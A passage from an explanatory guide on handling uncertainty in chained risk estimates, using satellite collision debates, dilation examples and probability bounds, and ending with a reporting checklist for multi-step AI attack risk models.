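Morris and colleagues show that the satellite calculation relies on a hidden prior distribution, spread evenly over an infinite plane. They think this prior may be defensible as a statement of belief, but doubt that it matches how often satellites pass at each distance. The difference can matter a lot in practice. For NASA's Terra satellite, the collision probabilities implied that manoeuvres would remove 91% of the risk, but the threshold for manoeuvring would catch only 71% of real collisions on average. For another satellite,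 it would catch 39%. The problem is worse for a chained AI risk model, because nobody has a record of comparable attacks to check the prior against.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, recommend changing the calculation to use distributions whose ranges have the stated coverage. In their example, a collision happens within a distance of 2, the true distance is 1.99, and noisy data put it at 5. The Bayesian 90% range is 2.01 to 9.57, which just excludes the true distance. Their method gives a range of 0 to 8.63 and a 22% chance of collision, compared with about 5% from the Bayesian method. One dataset proves little, but they also simulated 100,000 at each noise level. Their method gave more than 95% confidence that there would be no collision about 5% of the time, while the Bayesian figure became more misleading as the noise grew.

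*Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Martin, Balch and Ferson, 2021) argues that this works only for one-sided claims, such as "the distance is below 2". When the true distance is 2, the same method tends to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance is below 1.5 or above 2.5. Martin, Balch and Ferson would keep the ranges but read them as a possibility distribution. The support for a claim is then 1 minus the highest possibility of any value that would make the claim false, so the false claim here gets little support as long as some distance between 1.5 and 2.5 remains plausible.

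A possibility distribution avoids the problem because it drops the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 1. Under that rule, a method that cannot give a collision more than 0.5% has to give safety at least 99.5%. Without it, belief and possibility can leave both claims with little support. But the guarantee of coverage depends on knowing how measurement errors behave. Nobody knows how the expert's errors behave in the five-factor chain, so the theorem is a reason to distrust the range there and doesn't supply a better one.

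### What to do when the data show nothing

NASA's analysts give a different reply, about decisions. Balch and colleagues propose moving a satellite whenever the regions that probably contain it and the other object overlap. If each region has a chance $\alpha$ of missing its object, this rule caps the collision rate at $2\alpha$. Hejduk and colleagues tested a version of the rule on past encounters of twelve NASA spacecraft. For the poorly tracked encounters, with decisions made two days before the encounter, the usual threshold called for 48 manoeuvres and the overlap rule called for 364.

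Manoeuvres carry their own risks, since thrusters can stick and missions can lose data. Operators also accept that about 95% of the debris that could destroy a satellite is too small to track. Hejduk and colleagues therefore want evidence of danger before anyone moves a satellite, and their default is to do nothing. Hejduk and Snow later complain in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (2024) that many proposed alternatives don't go beyond theory.

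This is a good defence of NASA's policy, but it doesn't make the low probability evidence that the satellite is safe. Hejduk and colleagues themselves classify a low probability from poor tracking as "no conclusion", not as "safe". Whether to act on "no conclusion" depends on who has to prove what. An operator who needs a reason to move the satellite will leave it where it is, while a regulator who requires a developer to show that a system is below the limit would refuse approval on evidence of the same quality. A risk model that reports only 0.00005 doesn't show which of these situations the decision-maker is in.

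### The case against wide bounds

Wide bounds are less likely than narrow ranges to convey false confidence, but they can be uninformative. A range of 0 to 100%, for example, doesn't help a regulator choose anything. Even Ferson, who usually defends bounds, calls it cowardice to report a worst-case interval when the analyst knows more.

The ends of a range are also often guesses, and multiplying several factors magnifies small changes in those guesses. If each of five factors lies between 0.1 and 0.4, their product is at most 0.0102. If someone decides that 0.5 is a more prudent maximum for each factor, the highest product roughly triples to 0.031.

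Bounds on a probability can widen when new evidence is added, a problem called dilation. Two coins are enough to show it. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads with an unknown probability $\theta$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both out of sight. The probability that the fair coin shows heads is 0.5.

Now a truthful observer reports that the coins match. The probability of a match was

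$$0.5\,\theta+0.5\,(1-\theta)=0.5,$$

so the probability that the fair coin shows heads, given a match, is

$$\frac{0.5\,\theta}{0.5}=\theta.$$

The answer could be anything from 0 to 1. If the observer had reported that the coins differ, the answer would have been $1-\theta$, which has the same range. Either report therefore turns a precise probability into total ignorance.

Critics of imprecise probabilities find this absurd. Suppose someone judges every bet by the least favorable probability in their range. Before the report, they would pay 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the fair coin shows heads. After either report, they would pay nothing. They might therefore pay to avoid hearing the report, even though it is free. A Bayesian who gave $\theta$ a uniform distribution would keep the probability of heads at 0.5 after either report.

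RAMAS replies that imprecision and probability are different kinds of uncertainty, and that paying to avoid evidence makes sense only to someone who treats them as the same. In practice, someone can also avoid the problem by deciding beforehand to buy the ticket and ignore the report. The answers after the two reports are $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, which average 0.5 whatever $\theta$ is, so the buyer keeps an even chance. The Bayesian's 0.5 also depends on a belief about the second coin that no evidence supports.

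Dilation can happen in ordinary work. RAMAS describes a disease that affects 1 person in 100 and a test that is always right. A patient's result is missing. If clinics lose results at random, the probability that the patient has the disease is still 1%. If patients hide positive results, it could be 100%, and if only negative results go missing, it is 0. Knowing a little about why results go missing restores most of the precision. If positive results are between a tenth and ten times as likely to go missing as negative ones, the probability is between 0.1% and 9%.

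### When a wide bound is still useful

The Monty Hall problem shows that a dilated bound can still settle a decision. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. If the car is behind the contestant's door, the host had two doors to choose from, and nobody knows how he chooses. Let $q$ be the probability that he would then open the door he did. The probability that the contestant's door hides the car is

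$$\frac{q}{1+q},$$

which is between 0 and 1/2. It was exactly 1/3 before, so it has dilated. But the other door has a probability between 1/2 and 1, so switching is never worse, and the contestant doesn't need to know $q$.

The same reasoning applies to a risk limit. If the bound lies wholly on one side of the limit, it shows whether the risk exceeds the limit, but if the bound straddles the limit, the evidence in the model is not enough to tell. The second conclusion holds only if the bound is as tight as the evidence allows, since repeated variables or step-by-step multiplication can widen it. RAMAS calls it a myth that fully accounting for uncertainty always produces a range too wide to use, but the range is too wide for the five-factor chain when only percentiles are given.

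### Narrowing bounds legitimately

An analyst can narrow a bound by adding facts. Suppose for now that 0.1 and 0.4 are firm limits for each factor in the chain. The table gives bounds on the mean of the product, which the regulator compares with 0.001.

| Known about each factor | Any dependence | Positive dependence or none | Negative dependence or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits only | 0.00001 to 0.0102 | 0.00001 to 0.0102 | 0.00001 to 0.0102 |
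| Limits and a median of 0.2 | 0.00006 to 0.0053 | 0.00008 to 0.0053 | 0.00006 to 0.0024 |
| Log-uniform between the limits | 0.00032 to 0.0015 | 0.00047 to 0.0015 | 0.00032 to 0.00047 |

Knowing a median halves the highest possible mean. Knowing the shape as well lowers it to 0.0015, which is still above the limit. The sign of the dependence between the factors matters most once the shape is known. If high values of one factor never tend to go with high values of the others, the mean is at most 0.00047 and the attack is under the limit. If the dependence is positive, as it would be with an unknown level of attacker skill, only the bottom of the range moves, which doesn't help the regulator decide whether the attack is under the limit.

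Each added fact needs a source that existed before anyone saw its effect on the answer. If an analyst tries one distribution shape after another until the range no longer crosses the limit, the range is narrower but the analyst has no new information to justify it.

### Choosing a method

| What the analyst knows | Method | How it typically misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Good data on every input and on how they vary together | Monte Carlo or Latin hypercube sampling | Many digits suggest that the model itself is right |
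| Variation from case to case, around constants that are uncertain | Nested sampling | Somebody invented the distributions in the outer loop |
| Expert percentiles, a reason for the shape, and a likely shared cause | Monte Carlo with the shared cause in the model | Leaving out the cause makes disasters look too rare |
| Firm limits and nothing else | Intervals | Readers take 90% ranges for firm limits, or the ends for likely values |
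| Limits with a median, mean or percentiles | Probability boxes | The worst case may be a distribution that no expert would accept |
| Several experts' ranges, which may conflict | Evidence theory, with averaging | Readers take a belief of 0 for safety |
| Data on some inputs, nested expert ranges for others | The hybrid method | One shared confidence level quietly ties the experts together |
| Several plausible models of the same event | Separate results for each model | An average depends mostly on a guessed weight |

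A real model usually fits more than one row. When two methods suit the evidence equally well, running both is worthwhile, because if the decision changes with the method, it depends on something nobody has established.

### A reporting checklist for chained AI risk models

1. **Question.** State the event, the period, the limit that matters and whether the headline figure is a mean or a median.
2. **Factors.** For each one, give the exact wording of the question, including "given that every earlier step succeeded". Say who answered it, from what evidence and when.
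3. **Distributions.** Give the percentiles that the expert stated, the shape that the analyst chose and the reason. Report the result with at least one other shape.
4. **Calibration.** Say whether anyone tested the experts on questions with known answers. If nobody did, repeat the calculation with wider ranges.
5. **Experts.** Keep each expert's answers together, and show the result for each expert as well as the combined one.
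6. **Dependence.** Run the model a second time under strong dependence, using the same random number for every factor in a run. Report the mean, the 90% range and the chance of exceeding the limit from both runs, and the correlation at which the decision changes. If safeguards back each other up, let them fail together. Don't describe the second run as the worst case.
7. **Choices.** List every factor that depends on what attackers or defenders decide to do, and give the result if they choose well.
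8. **Structure.** List the routes to harm and the steps that the model leaves out. Give the result of at least one rival model, and say how likely it is that the argument behind the main one is flawed.
9. **Computation.** Give the number of runs and the sampling error, and publish the file.
10. **Conclusion.** Say whether the result is above the limit, below it or inconclusive. If it is inconclusive, say what happens by default and which fact would settle it.

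The summary at the top of a report on the five-factor chain might read: "We estimate that an attack succeeds with a mean probability of 0.0005 if our errors about the five steps are unrelated, and 0.0029 if they all go in the same direction. The mean reaches the limit of 0.001 at a correlation of about 0.39. We have no evidence about the correlation, so we cannot say whether the probability is over the limit. All five ranges come from one expert, whose calibration we did not test. We assumed that attackers have only one route. The most useful next step would be to find out how much attackers' skill varies."
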